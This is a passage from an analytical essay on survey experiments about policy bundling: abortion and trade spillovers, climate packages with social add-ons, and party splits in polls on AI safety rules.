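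This null result seems to conflict with the work of Gennaioli and colleagues, who widened disagreement over economic policy by having people choose a cultural enemy and describe the threat. That task is a stronger reminder of the culture war than reading a short passage. The policies also differed. In the Gennaioli study, cultural conflict mostly exaggerated existing differences, and Bonomi suggests that conservatives and progressives had no well-known disagreement over the CPTPP to exaggerate. The same may be true of AI testing, in which case a background culture war would barely change support for a testing rule until someone connected the two.

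The abortion stance might also have worked as a hidden party cue, and Bonomi tested this explanation in several ways:

- **Independents.** Among people who placed themselves exactly in the middle of a five-point party scale, the results were very similar. For the argument in favour of the pact they were stronger, with a disagreement spillover and a backlash of nearly 20 points each. People with no party to follow should have reacted less if party were the whole cause.
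- **Party as a control.** Not every Democrat is pro-choice and not every Republican is pro-life, so the analysis could separate disagreement with the speaker about abortion from a mismatch between the speaker's stance and the listener's party. With both in the regression, disagreement about abortion lowered support by 15.9 points after the argument for the pact, and the party mismatch had no clear effect.
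- **A speaker without a party.** In the follow-up survey with non-partisan speakers, pro-choice respondents who read the bundle with the pro-life stance were still 11.3 points less favourable to the pact than those who read the trade argument alone, with a standard error of 3.6.

Party seems to have played some part when the speaker argued against the pact. After Bonomi added the party variables, the loss from disagreement about abortion fell from 20.3 points to 14.8, and a party mismatch accounted for another 10.6 points. With further controls for age, religion and other traits, the estimate for party was 9.7 points and no longer statistically significant. Describing the speaker as non-partisan is also an imperfect check, because a listener can believe he belongs to no party and still be sure how he votes. There is good evidence that disagreement over abortion matters in its own right, but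 it does not rule out a contribution from party.

### The speaker has to be the same

In another condition of the follow-up survey, probably the most useful one for anyone planning a campaign, respondents read both the pro-life passage and the argument for the pact but learned that they came from different speakers in different contexts. Everyone in the follow-up had taken the original survey without reading a trade message, so Bonomi could measure how each person's opinion had changed since then.

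| Follow-up condition, compared with the trade argument alone | Pro-choice respondents | Pro-life respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life stance and trade argument from one speaker | −11.3 (3.6) | +6.1 (7.7) |
| Pro-life stance and trade argument from different speakers | +0.7 (3.6) | −5.1 (7.4) |

Among pro-choice respondents, the loss disappeared when a different person made the case for trade. They had read the same words about abortion and the pact, so neither the topic nor the offence was enough by itself to cause the loss. It occurred only when the person giving the advice also held the view they rejected. The estimates for pro-life respondents are too uncertain to show much, because only about a quarter of the sample was pro-life. Even for pro-choice respondents, the margin of error includes a loss of about 6 points when a different person made the case.

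If this result carries over to AI, a pro-life senator and a pro-choice senator could each argue for the same testing rule without reducing support for it among the other's audience, provided that each audience heard mainly its own senator. A scientist who never discusses abortion could also argue for the rule without losing support over what either senator had said. However, the experiment's speakers were unconnected, whereas members of a coalition appear on the same stage and sign the same letters. Listeners' reactions to allies may fall somewhere between their reactions to a single speaker and to two unrelated ones. The issues are even harder to separate in a single bill, since its sponsors are asking for everything in it at once.

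### A second pair of issues, and the reverse direction

Bonomi used the Prolific study to test whether the effect extended beyond abortion and trade, this time pairing transgender rights with taxes. The tax proposal would cut income taxes sharply and replace the revenue with a value-added tax, a kind of sales tax that the United States does not have. Some respondents read only this proposal, while others read it from a speaker who also called adoption by LGBTQ people "against the rules of nature" and wanted to ban transgender people from adopting.

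Among opponents of the ban, support for the tax reform was 8.1 points lower when the speaker also endorsed the ban, with a standard error of 4.0. Among supporters of the ban, it was 1.9 points lower, with a standard error of 4.6. These results agree with the trade experiment but are too imprecise to add much to it. The loss among opponents could be anything from almost nothing to about 16 points, and a gain of 7 points among supporters is still possible. No speaker in this study defended transgender adoption, so we can't tell from it how conservatives would react to left-coded content. The only evidence on that in these experiments is the reaction of pro-life respondents to the pro-choice speaker.

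Bonomi also tested whether disagreement about economics spreads to social issues. People gave their opinion on the pact before reading the speech and their opinion on abortion afterwards. When the pro-life speaker also favoured the pact, the share of the pact's opponents who took the pro-life side fell by an estimated 1.2 points. A similar test of taxes and transgender adoption found a change of −3.6 points among opponents of the tax reform, and neither change was statistically significant.

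The test was too small to establish that a stranger's opinion of a trade pact does not change people's minds about abortion. That result would make sense, because people have usually held their views on abortion for years and care about them deeply. But only 131 people in the test opposed the pact, so the margin of error was more than 17 points in either direction, and the test could have missed an effect as large as the main disagreement spillover. The tax test was better, but it could not exclude a loss of 12 points. The finding that social disagreement affects economic opinions is therefore much better supported than the finding that economic disagreement does not affect social opinions.

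### Why agreement should have helped

Bonomi compares two kinds of explanation for why a speaker's view of abortion might change listeners' opinions of a trade pact. In one, listeners use the moral stance to judge how far they can trust the speaker's advice. In the other, the stance provokes them into taking sides.

There are two models based on trust. In the competence model, everyone wants the same thing from trade policy, but listeners think that people who share their morals are better informed. A progressive might assume, for example, that conservatives pay less attention to science. After hearing the advice, the listener's odds that it is right are

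$$\frac{p(\theta)}{1-p(\theta)} = I(\theta)\,\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability the listener gave to the recommended position being right before hearing the speaker, and $p(\theta)$ is the probability afterwards. The letter $\theta$ is $A$ for a speaker whose morals the listener shares and $M$ for one whose morals the listener rejects. $I(\theta)$ is how many times more often such a speaker gives this advice when it is right than when it is wrong. For a speaker who knows nothing, $I$ equals 1, and the listener's opinion stays the same. Ignorant advice is useless in this model but never counterproductive, so the model cannot explain backlash.

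There is independent evidence that people confuse political agreement with competence. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, found that participants thought politically like-minded people were better at tasks unrelated to politics, and turned to them for help even when others were more accurate. Because the study compared like-minded advisers with opposed ones, it can't show whether participants overrated their allies or underrated their opponents.

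In the model based on shared goals, every speaker is perfectly informed, but some want different things from the listener. If $G(\theta)$ is the probability that the listener and the speaker benefit from the same policy, then

$$p(\theta) = \frac{G(\theta)\,\pi_0}{G(\theta)\,\pi_0 + (1-G(\theta))(1-\pi_0)}$$

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that the pact would be good for them. If a speaker recommends it and there is an 80% chance that the speaker shares the listener's interests, the listener's confidence rises to 86%. If the probability of shared interests, $G$, is only 40%, the listener's confidence falls to 50%, because the speaker's interests are more likely to conflict with the listener's than to match them. The model can explain backlash, which occurs whenever $G$ is below one half.

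Neither model of trust can easily explain why agreement made no difference. A person who hears only the trade advice doesn't know the speaker's morals and has to allow for both possibilities. Their confidence in the advice is an average,

$$p(U) = \lambda\,p(A) + (1-\lambda)\,p(M)$$

where $\lambda$ is the chance they give to the speaker sharing their morals. If learning that the speaker disagrees with them lowers their confidence below this average, then learning that the speaker agrees must raise it above. The gain should equal the loss multiplied by $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$.

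In the follow-up survey, Bonomi asked people who had read only the trade argument to guess whether the speaker agreed with them about abortion, and about 40% of those who guessed thought the speaker disagreed. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, agreement should have raised support by two thirds as much as disagreement lowered it, a gain of about 8.5 points for the argument in favour of the pact and 13.5 points for the argument against it. The actual gains were 2.4 and 0.6 points, and the upper end of the margin of error was about 7 points in both cases. The calculation assumes that support changes in proportion to confidence, and a ceiling effect could have hidden part of the gain when the speaker favoured the pact.

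The trust models could still be right if people normally assume that a speaker shares their morals. Agreement would then tell them nothing new, while disagreement would surprise them. To fit the results for the argument against the pact, listeners would have to put the chance of disagreement at about a quarter or less. The 40% figure suggests that they put it higher, but it is weak evidence because it leaves out everyone who declined to guess, and being asked may have made people consider a disagreement that had not occurred to them. Bonomi also accepts that a more complicated model of rational trust might predict losses without gains.

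### The identity model

Bonomi prefers an explanation in which moral disagreement makes people think as members of a group. It is a relative of identity-protective cognition, but the trigger is a conflict with the speaker and not a threat from the evidence. The listener starts with the confidence they would have had after hearing the trade advice alone, and then adjusts it:

$$\log\frac{p(\theta)}{1-p(\theta)} = \log\frac{p(U)}{1-p(U)} + \eta(\theta)\,d(\theta)$$

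Here $\eta$ measures how strongly the speaker's moral stance makes the listener identify with their own moral group. The term $d$ measures whether the recommended position seems typical of that group or of its opponents, and it is negative when the position seems typical of the opponents.

When a pro-choice listener hears a pro-life speaker recommend the pact, the conflict over abortion reminds the listener that they are a progressive, so $\eta$ rises above zero. The speaker's endorsement makes the pact look like something conservatives want, so $d$ is negative and the listener becomes less confident in the pact. If the speaker is pro-choice, there is no conflict, so the model sets $\eta$ to zero and the listener judges the trade argument as if the speaker had not mentioned abortion. If one person expresses the pro-life view and another recommends the pact, the listener has less reason to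 connect the pact with conservatives, so $d$ is close to zero and the listener loses little confidence in the pact.

In this model, backlash happens when the identity reaction is larger than the argument's persuasive effect. That fits the trade results, where a similar reaction outweighed the weak argument for the pact but only partly offset the strong argument against it.

The model's main weakness is that it avoids predicting agreement spillovers only by assuming that $\eta$ is zero when the speaker agrees with the listener, which the mathematics does not require. Bonomi bases this assumption on social psychology research finding that conflict and threats strengthen people's attachment to their groups, and notes that a small positive $\eta$ would produce a small agreement spillover. The asymmetry was also a surprise, since Bonomi's registered plan for the study, *Experimental Design for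 Recommendation Bundling*, listed agreement spillovers as a hypothesis to test alongside disagreement spillovers and backlash.

The experiment with different speakers does not favour identity over trust either. Somebody else's view on abortion does not help a listener judge whether to trust the trade speaker, so the trust models also predict no loss of support when the speakers differ. The case for the identity model rests almost entirely on the finding that agreement on the moral issue did not raise support. A cleaner test would be to tell listeners that the speaker is an acknowledged expert whose interests match their own, and see whether rejecting the speaker's moral stance still lowers their support.

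### From a trade pact to AI safety rules

Several features of the experiments probably made the losses larger than they would be for an AI rule in real politics. The abortion passages were blunt and uncompromising, and about as long as the trade argument. Respondents gave their opinion straight after reading, before the irritation could fade. Their opinions of the pact were also easy to change. Three sentences against it cut support from about 84% to 37%. Few political messages have nearly that much effect on an issue people have thought about. Voters who have already formed a view of AI from using it at work may be harder to sway in either direction.

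The blunt wording may also have affected the results for agreement. The survey counted people as pro-choice if they opposed strict restrictions on abortion even "somewhat". Some of them must have disliked a speech demanding abortion with no restrictions, yet the analysis treated them as agreeing with the speaker. Likewise, a person who supports strict limits may not like an appeal to God. If people in the "shared stance" groups only partly agreed with the speaker, the experiment would have understated the effect of full agreement.

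The respondents were online workers paid between 75 cents and a dollar for a four-minute survey, not a representative sample of the country. About three quarters of those in the follow-up were pro-choice, so the combined estimates mainly describe how pro-choice people react to a pro-life speaker. The evidence on how Republicans react to left-coded content, which is half of the question about AI, comes from far fewer respondents.

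All of these results also come from one researcher's samples. The registry entry, *Information Bundling and Polarizing Persuasion* (Bonomi, 2024), set a target of 5,000 people for abortion and trade and up to 12,000 in all, and listed no public data when last updated in August 2024. The registered plan also included race-based affirmative action and Medicare drug prices, but the published experiments cover neither. Affirmative action would have been a useful comparison for AI bills that deal with discrimination.

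In the plan, Bonomi predicted that spillovers would be larger when the social issue is important to the listener and the other issue is unfamiliar. Both conditions would hold for a speech that combined abortion or immigration with the licensing of advanced AI models. However, the speeches in the experiments came from an unnamed politician whom listeners knew only from the passage. A well-known AI scientist's reputation might limit the damage from a single unwelcome opinion.

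The experiments are easy to interpret because abortion has no bearing on whether a trade pact creates jobs. But contested content in an AI bill is often part of how the rule would work. If the office that tests AI models for dangerous abilities must also check them for political bias, a voter who distrusts the bias checks has a direct reason to distrust the office. That voter's support for testing could then fall even if they do not object to the sponsor, and changing the spokesperson would not restore it.

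## How adding social policies changes support for a whole package

When a bill includes contested social policies, voters have to judge them together with the rest of the bill. Researchers have tested this most directly on climate policy, where politicians have tried adding both left-leaning and right-leaning policies. The Green New Deal, a resolution that House Democrats introduced in 2019, combined clean energy and public transport with living-wage jobs, stronger unions and money for higher education. The Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act, a bipartisan bill from the same year, paired a carbon tax with a pause on new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules, which might appeal to conservatives. Two survey experiments on packages like these reached conflicting conclusions about whether bundling increases support.

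### Choosing between two packages

Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, surveyed 2,476 Americans in summer 2019. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two options with randomly selected features. Each option was a climate package with six features: a social programme, an economic programme, a carbon tax with a specified use for its revenue, the rise in a household's monthly energy costs, annual government spending, and the bill's sponsors. Some packages had no social programme, no economic programme or no carbon tax. There were 1,440 possible packages, and each person chose one package from each of three pairs.

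A single choice says little about any one feature. Someone who picks a package with affordable housing and $10 a month in extra energy costs over one with free college and $55 may care only about the energy costs. Over thousands of choices, though, random assignment gives the packages with affordable housing the same average mix of costs, sponsors and other features as the packages with no social programme. If people choose the housing packages more often, housing must be the reason. The difference is called the average marginal component effect:

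$$\text{effect of housing} = P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{housing}) - P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{no social programme})$$

Each $P$ is the share of such packages that people chose. For affordable housing, the effect was 11 percentage points. People chose one package from each pair, so the average package was chosen half the time. If the computer used each social programme equally often, people chose packages with no social programme about 43% of the time and packages with affordable housing about 54% of the time.

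| Item added to the climate package | Effect on being chosen, in points | Republicans' response |
|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 | No clear loss |
| Affordable housing | +11 | No clear change |
| Unionised clean energy jobs | +10 | No clear loss |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 | No clear change |
| Free college tuition | +8 | Chose it less often |
| Government-run health insurance | +7 | Chose it less often |
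| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 | No clear loss |

Every item raised overall support for the package, but free college and government health insurance raised it among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans. Judging by the number of choices analysed for each party, the sample had about 1,040 Democrats and 660 Republicans. An item that raised support among Democrats as much as it lowered support among Republicans would therefore still have shown an overall gain. Free college and government health insurance would probably have added less support in an evenly divided electorate.

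Some climate measures were just as divisive. In a second conjoint experiment with the same people, Bergquist and colleagues found that a plan to shut coal plants by 2030 made Democrats 9 points more likely to choose a package and Republicans about 9 points less likely.

The gains in the table exclude any extra cost of the added policies. Each package had a stated price, so the 11-point effect of affordable housing compares packages with the same average cost to households and the government. In practice, housing programmes cost money, and raising annual spending from $100 billion to $500 billion made a package 9 points less popular, which would cancel most of the gain from housing. An extra $25 a month on household energy bills, from $10 to $35, lowered support by 12 points, as much as the job guarantee raised it.

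A forced choice also can't show whether anyone supports a package. People who oppose all climate policy still have to pick one of the two packages, and they may pick the one with cheap housing because they want the housing. Republicans and Democrats each choose the average package half the time, however much they differ in their support for climate policy. The experiment can therefore show which additions appeal to each party, but it can't measure the partisan gap in support for a package.

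A positive average effect doesn't mean that most people like the item, because strong feelings count for more than weak ones. Suppose 60% of people dislike a programme just enough that it changes their choice in one out of ten pairs of packages, while 40% like it so much that it changes their choice in five out of ten. Its average effect is $0.4 \times 50 - 0.6 \times 10 = 14$ percentage points, even though most people would rather leave it out.

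### Rating one package at a time

*Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (Marshall, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from late summer 2021 in which 2,521 US adults rated four climate policies: a carbon tax whose revenue goes back to taxpayers, funding for energy research, a tax incentive for renewable energy, and a requirement that 80% of electricity be carbon-free by 2030. One group saw these policies alone. Each of the other four groups saw every policy combined with one kind of addition.

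The additions were social justice policies, economic redistribution, repairs to roads, bridges and railways, and a pause on new EPA rules. People in the social justice group saw one of three proposals: a commission to monitor how policies affect marginalised communities, a similar one for women and racial minorities, or a rule reserving at least a quarter of new infrastructure contracts for businesses owned by women or minorities. The redistribution policies included higher taxes on households earning over $400,000, monthly cash payments, a public health insurance option and unionised clean energy jobs.

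Respondents said whether they strongly opposed, slightly opposed, slightly supported or strongly supported each package, and the researchers scored these answers as 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The table's second column gives the change in the average score for the whole sample. The other columns compare people who called themselves liberal or very liberal with those who called themselves conservative or very conservative.

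| Climate policies presented | Change in overall score | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| With social justice | −0.05 | 0.725 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| With economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| With infrastructure | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| With a pause on EPA rules | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

No addition increased support. Adding the social justice policies lowered the average score by 0.05, and adding the pause on EPA rules lowered it by 0.08, each with a standard error of 0.02. The average would fall by 0.05 if 15% of respondents each moved down one step, for example from slight support to slight opposition, and by 0.08 if 24% did.

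The social justice policies reduced support most on the right. Scores fell by 0.09 among both conservatives and the somewhat conservative. They rose by 0.05 among the very liberal, but that group was so small that the rise could easily be due to chance. Among the somewhat liberal, scores fell by 0.05, which just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. If that fall is real, the package also lost some support left of centre, and the split was not purely between left and right.

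Adding a pause on EPA rules to the package lowered support scores by 0.11 or 0.12 in all three liberal groups. The pause was meant to attract conservatives, but support also fell by 0.07 among the somewhat conservative and hardly changed among those further right. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank from 0.27 to 0.13 only because liberals became less supportive, so a sponsor might mistake the smaller gap for a sign that the concession had worked.

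The paper's abstract states that the social justice policies increased polarisation, but the evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests. The gap widened from 0.27 to 0.35, with a *p*-value of 0.08. If the policies had no effect on the gap, chance alone would produce a change at least this large about 8% of the time, and researchers normally require less than 5%. The evidence that the EPA pause narrowed the gap is much stronger, with a *p*-value of 0.004. There is good evidence that the social justice policies lowered support for the package, but only suggestive evidence that they widened the gap.

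The gaps also leave out about half the sample, because they compare only the outer ideological groups. The survey offered no moderate option. Results were consistent when party identification replaced ideology, but the published gaps are between liberals and conservatives. Party and ideology were only moderately correlated in the sample, at 0.54, so the partisan gap may have changed by less.

### Why the two studies disagree

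The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, because they mostly tested different things. Bergquist and colleagues tested housing, wages, jobs, college and health insurance, but nothing about race or gender. Politicians argue about all of these policies, but they are not culture-war issues in the sense used here. Marshall and colleagues included race-conscious policies, which are culture-war issues, and found that they lowered support. The earlier study therefore doesn't support adding racial equity measures to an AI bill.

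The studies seem to conflict where they overlap. Both tested public health insurance and unionised clean energy jobs. These policies made a package more likely to be chosen in the forced-choice study, but the rating study included them in its redistribution group, which left the average rating unchanged. The form of the question could explain the difference. A voter who slightly opposes a carbon tax may prefer the version that comes with better health insurance and still slightly oppose it. That would count as a gain in a forced choice, while the voter's rating would stay at 0.33. The rating study also had fewer people in each group, but its margin of error on redistribution is about 0.04 either way, so it would probably have detected a large change.

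In UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations*, Matt Burgess, one of Marshall's co-authors, says the average American is economically liberal and socially conservative, so redistribution has more potential supporters than social justice policies. That explanation fits the social justice result, but it fits less well with the biggest loss of support, which came from pausing EPA rules and has nothing to do with race or gender. People who want lower emissions have a practical reason to dislike the pause, because the package would cut emissions with a tax while stopping the EPA from cutting them in other ways.

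Another experiment, published as *Unequal Risks, Unequal Responses* (2026) and described in Zhao's *Does Framing Climate Change as a Racial Issue Backfire?* (2026), compared race and class more directly. More than 2,800 Americans answered questions about climate change, most of them after reading a news article on flooding or heat waves. Some versions of the article presented Black communities as most at risk, some presented poor or working-class communities as most at risk, and some singled out no group. The articles about Black communities made some readers less willing to help the places affected, particularly White readers and people who doubt that racial discrimination is a serious problem. The articles about class didn't have this effect and sometimes increased support. These results suggest that economic content is less likely to reduce support than racial content. But the experiment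 measured support for helping the communities in the articles, so it can't show whether opposition would spread to an unrelated policy in the same bill.

Party labels may also have contributed to the disagreement. In the conjoint experiment, respondents saw whether a bill had Democratic or bipartisan sponsors, and Republicans preferred bipartisan ones. Marshall's team removed all mention of party, so respondents may have inferred the party behind a package from its social justice policies. That inference would have mattered less in the conjoint experiment, where respondents were shown the sponsors.

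McConnell (2022), in *‘The Green New Deal’ as partisan cue*, found that a policy's name alone can lower support for it. In early 2021, 1,203 people in the rural western United States rated a policy to reduce greenhouse gases, create millions of jobs and invest in infrastructure. Those who were told it was called the Green New Deal rated it 0.64 points lower on average on a seven-point scale. McConnell reports this as 9.1 percentage points, which is a share of the scale, not of respondents. The drop was 0.93 points among Republicans and 0.29 among Democrats, though the Democrats' drop could have been due to chance. The gap between the parties' average ratings was 3.0 points without the name and 3.6 with it.

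The survey had a response rate of only 0.9%, and rural westerners are not typical Americans, but the experiment is useful because every version described the same bundle, so the name must have caused the loss of support. McConnell also cites earlier polling on how the name acquired its meaning. In December 2018, when few people had heard of the Green New Deal, 81% of registered voters supported a description of it, including 57% of conservative Republicans. By April 2019, 59% of voters had heard of it, and Republican support had fallen sharply. The early poll accurately measured how people judged an unfamiliar list of policies, but it poorly predicted how they would judge it after months of partisan argument. Both package experiments measured the same kind of early reaction.

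### What a fall in package support can mean

These experiments measured support for the whole package, so conservatives may have given lower ratings only because they disliked the equity commission, while still liking the carbon tax as much as before. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how people combined the two parts, because they did not measure opinions of the added policies separately.

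A simple model shows how serious this problem is. Suppose people rate a package by taking a weighted average of its parts:

$$P = wC + (1-w)A$$

where $P$ is the rating of the package, $C$ is the rating of the climate policy alone, $A$ is the rating of the addition alone, and $w$ is the weight on the climate policy. Marshall's experiment measured $P$ and $C$ but neither $A$ nor $w$. If $w$ is 0.7, and conservatives would have rated the social justice policies at 0.20 and liberals at 0.75, then the model predicts

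$$P_{\text{conservatives}} = 0.7 \times 0.44 + 0.3 \times 0.20 \approx 0.37$$

$$P_{\text{liberals}} = 0.7 \times 0.71 + 0.3 \times 0.75 \approx 0.72$$

These ratings almost exactly match those in the experiment, even though nobody in the model has changed their opinion of the climate policy. Liberals in the model like the addition about as much as they already liked the policy, which explains why liberals in the experiment did not become more enthusiastic. The values of $w$ and $A$ are invented but not far-fetched.

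A different explanation fits the data equally well. Conservatives might have ignored the commission's own merits and concluded from its presence that the climate policy was a left-wing project, so that their rating of the policy itself fell from 0.44 to 0.37. If so, the change would be the kind the strong claim predicts, and some of the loss would remain after a sponsor dropped the commission.

Simple averaging fails in one case. Polls find that infrastructure spending is popular across the political spectrum. If conservatives rated it at 0.75, averaging with the same weights would have raised their score for the package from 0.44 to about 0.53, but the actual score was 0.45. Respondents seem to have given little credit for the part they liked, which Marshall's team attributes to negativity bias, a tendency to give bad features more weight than good ones. This result concerns how people weigh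 the parts of a package and is not evidence that opposition to one part has spread to another.

The gains in the conjoint experiment have the same ambiguity. People chose packages with affordable housing more often because they wanted affordable housing, and the data don't show that it made them like a carbon tax any better. The phrase "builds public support for climate action" in the paper's title is accurate only if choosing the package counts as supporting climate action. It may well count for a legislator, because the bill would cut emissions whatever voters' reasons for backing it.

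In a better experiment, one randomly chosen group would rate the addition alone, which would supply $A$. People who had rated the package would also say what they would think of the climate policy if Congress dropped the addition. If their answers matched those of people who had seen only the climate policy, opposition to the addition would not have spread to the climate policy. Bonomi's trade experiments came closer to this, because respondents heard about abortion but gave their opinion only of the trade pact.

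A bill's sponsors need legislators' votes as well as public support. Marshall and colleagues point out that politicians often bundle policies to win the votes of particular legislators. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 combined large investments in clean energy with provisions for oil and gas producers, partly to gain the support of Senator Joe Manchin, a moderate Democrat. An addition that makes a bill less popular can still win the votes it needs to pass the Senate, although the sponsors then have to defend a less popular law.

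### Newer experiments

*Public Support for Cross-Issue Compromises in the U.S.* (Hopkins, Lendway and Sigler, 2025) used four surveys with 5,250 respondents in total to study deals in which people gain on one issue and lose on another. These compromises had substantial support, but less than the popularity of their parts would suggest. People who lost on an issue they considered important were less supportive. Party differences in willingness to compromise shrank or disappeared when respondents faced concrete trade-offs. These results suggest that Democrats and Republicans might both be less likely to support an AI bill that contains something they strongly oppose.

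Voters face the same problem with ballot measures, where they must accept or reject several provisions with a single vote. *All or Nothing* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly varied how people were asked about real measures from the 2022 election. Disliked provisions carried extra weight, most of all on the most complex and least polarised issue. AI safety is complex and not yet polarised, so an unpopular clause might reduce support for an AI bill more than for a bill on a familiar dispute. This inference is tentative, because comparing a handful of measures can't separate the effect of complexity from that of their other differences.

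*Affective Climate Polarization and Public Support for Just Transition Policy Bundles* (Egler, Rhodes and Huddart, 2025) tested climate packages on people in Canada with more to lose from them. In March and April 2025, the study surveyed 3,400 residents of smaller communities in the four western provinces, which produce nearly all of the country's oil. Respondents used a scale from −5 to +5 to rate four climate policies on their own: a carbon tax on consumers, a carbon tax on industry, a rule requiring clean technology, and a rule requiring renewable electricity. They also rated six randomly chosen combinations, each pairing one of these policies with one of five supports: job training, energy subsidies, community-owned energy, incentives for low-carbon manufacturing, or regional public transport.

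Adding social policies generally raised support for the taxes, which had started out divisive, with strong opposition on the right. All five social policies raised support for the consumer tax, and all except energy subsidies raised support for the industrial tax. They tended to make the rules less popular, though the rules had started out with broad support across the political spectrum. Energy subsidies and community-owned energy were the two that reduced support for the rules.

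Averaging would also produce this pattern. A moderately popular job training scheme raises the average when paired with an unpopular tax and lowers it when paired with a very popular rule. Egler and colleagues prefer a fairness explanation, in which compensation makes a tax easier to accept but adds little when the policy has no visible cost. Either way, a testing requirement for AI is more like the Canadian rules than the taxes, because it regulates companies, most people already like it, and its costs to households are hard to see.

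The researchers also asked how warmly people felt towards supporters of renewable energy and supporters of fossil fuels, and counted anyone whose two ratings differed by more than 50 points out of 100 as strongly polarised. The additions changed support most among people who were not strongly polarised. Support barely changed among those hostile to supporters of renewable energy, while those hostile to supporters of fossil fuels became less supportive of some packages, including every combination with the industrial tax. Egler's team suggests that this second group saw help for oil-producing regions as an undeserved reward. Because few Americans have strong feelings about the two sides of the AI safety debate, most voters may be in the responsive group, whose support can rise or fall.

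This experiment is limited as evidence about the United States because the additions were economic, the respondents were Canadians in oil and gas country, and the survey took place at about the time a federal election was called in which the carbon tax was a major issue. The Canadian government's experience was less encouraging than the results for taxes. In 2019 it announced a "Just Transition Act" to help workers retrain, and right-wing politicians attacked the phrase as a threat to Alberta's jobs. The law that passed in 2024 was called the Sustainable Jobs Act and did not use the phrase "just transition". The survey also described the supports without that phrase, so it could not measure how much the phrase would have lowered approval.

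Bundling can also make unpopular proposals easier to accept. *Policy Bundling to Overcome Loss Aversion* starts from the idea that voters reject some worthwhile bills because losses feel larger than gains of the same size. In a laboratory study covering four areas of legislation, combining related bills, each with costs and benefits, raised support for them. A second study traced the effect to people paying less attention to the losses and more to the gains. The technique requires related bills that voters undervalue. An AI testing rule with 80% support is already popular, and a clause on immigration or transgender rights would be unlikely to make it more so.

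### From climate bills to AI bills

These experiments may understate the risk for AI safety policy, because liberals and conservatives were already 0.27 apart on the climate policies alone. A conservative would learn little about which side a climate bill belongs to from seeing an equity commission in it, but the same commission in an AI bill might be the first sign that the bill comes from the left. Conservatives also rated the climate policies below the midpoint of the scale, so they had less support to withdraw than Republicans would have for a popular AI testing rule.

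Marshall's social justice policies resemble the requirements in some AI proposals to check systems for discrimination, but no study here added a conservative culture-war issue to a climate policy. Pausing EPA rules is a conservative cause but not a culture-war issue. It is therefore uncertain how Democrats would rate a package like Senator Blackburn's, which combines the evaluation of dangerous AI systems with audits for bias against conservatives. Liberals did become less supportive of a policy they like when it was paired with the EPA pause, which reduced their support more than the social justice policies reduced support among conservatives.

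AI bills that would create federal safety rules and override state ones are a closer parallel to the pause. Voters who want strict rules for AI companies could reasonably think that losing state laws would make AI less safe, just as liberals could think the pause would harm the climate. If these voters' support for such a bill fell, a pollster who asked only about the whole bill could easily and wrongly conclude that they had lost interest in testing AI.

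## What Americans think of AI safety rules, alone and with other considerations attached

The experiments on trade, taxes and climate show how support for a policy can change when an advocate adds contested content to it. Most of the evidence on AI rules comes from polls, which can show how much cross-party support the rules have now and which considerations already divide the parties when a pollster mentions them.

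### Support for the rules alone

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a policy and research group in Washington, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. Cawley (2026), in *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, reported the results by party. Support for a guaranteed off switch was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans, and support for mandatory safety tests before release was 72% in each party. Asked whether developers should hold off building AI until they can control it, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed. If each party supplied about 400 of the respondents, the gaps between parties have a margin of error of at least 6 points, so the 5-point gap on the off switch could be due to sampling error.

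The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) campaigns for regulation. Its *New Polling* describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about "the urgent need for public oversight of AI", and its sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, builds support for legislation. An advocacy group can run an honest poll, but it chooses the questions. In early 2026 AIPI polled voters in ten toss-up House districts and in eight states, most of them with competitive Senate races. In each poll, 81% preferred regulatory guardrails. Only 8% in the districts and 6% in the states chose the alternative, no regulation.

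Rasmussen Reports, a polling company that pays for its own surveys, gave opponents of regulation a more attractive answer to choose. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, 64% of 1,074 likely voters said in September 2026 that the government needs to regulate AI, while 26% wanted it to stay out of the way and let the free market decide. That is still a large majority, but 17 points smaller than AIPI's. Some of the difference may be because AIPI polled battleground districts and states.

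Four polls by organisations that do not campaign on AI give separate figures for each party:

- The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports how many thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.
- AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling institute, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, summarised the results.
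- Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed registered voters in early October 2026. The party figures appear in a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).
- Political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran a national poll in April 2025, which they described in Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

The table sets their results beside AIPI's. It includes one more AIPI question from June, about a "formal review process" that the most advanced models would have to go through before wide release, which comes from the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

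| What respondents supported or agreed with | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety tests before release | AIPI, June 2026, in Cawley | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Guaranteed off switch | AIPI, June 2026, in Cawley | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Formal government review before release | AIPI, June 2026, in the Star-Telegram | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Strict government regulation of AI | UMass, April 2025, in Eichen and colleagues | 66% | 54% | 12 |
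| Stricter government regulation of AI | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026, in 商傳媒 | 80% | 61% | 19 |
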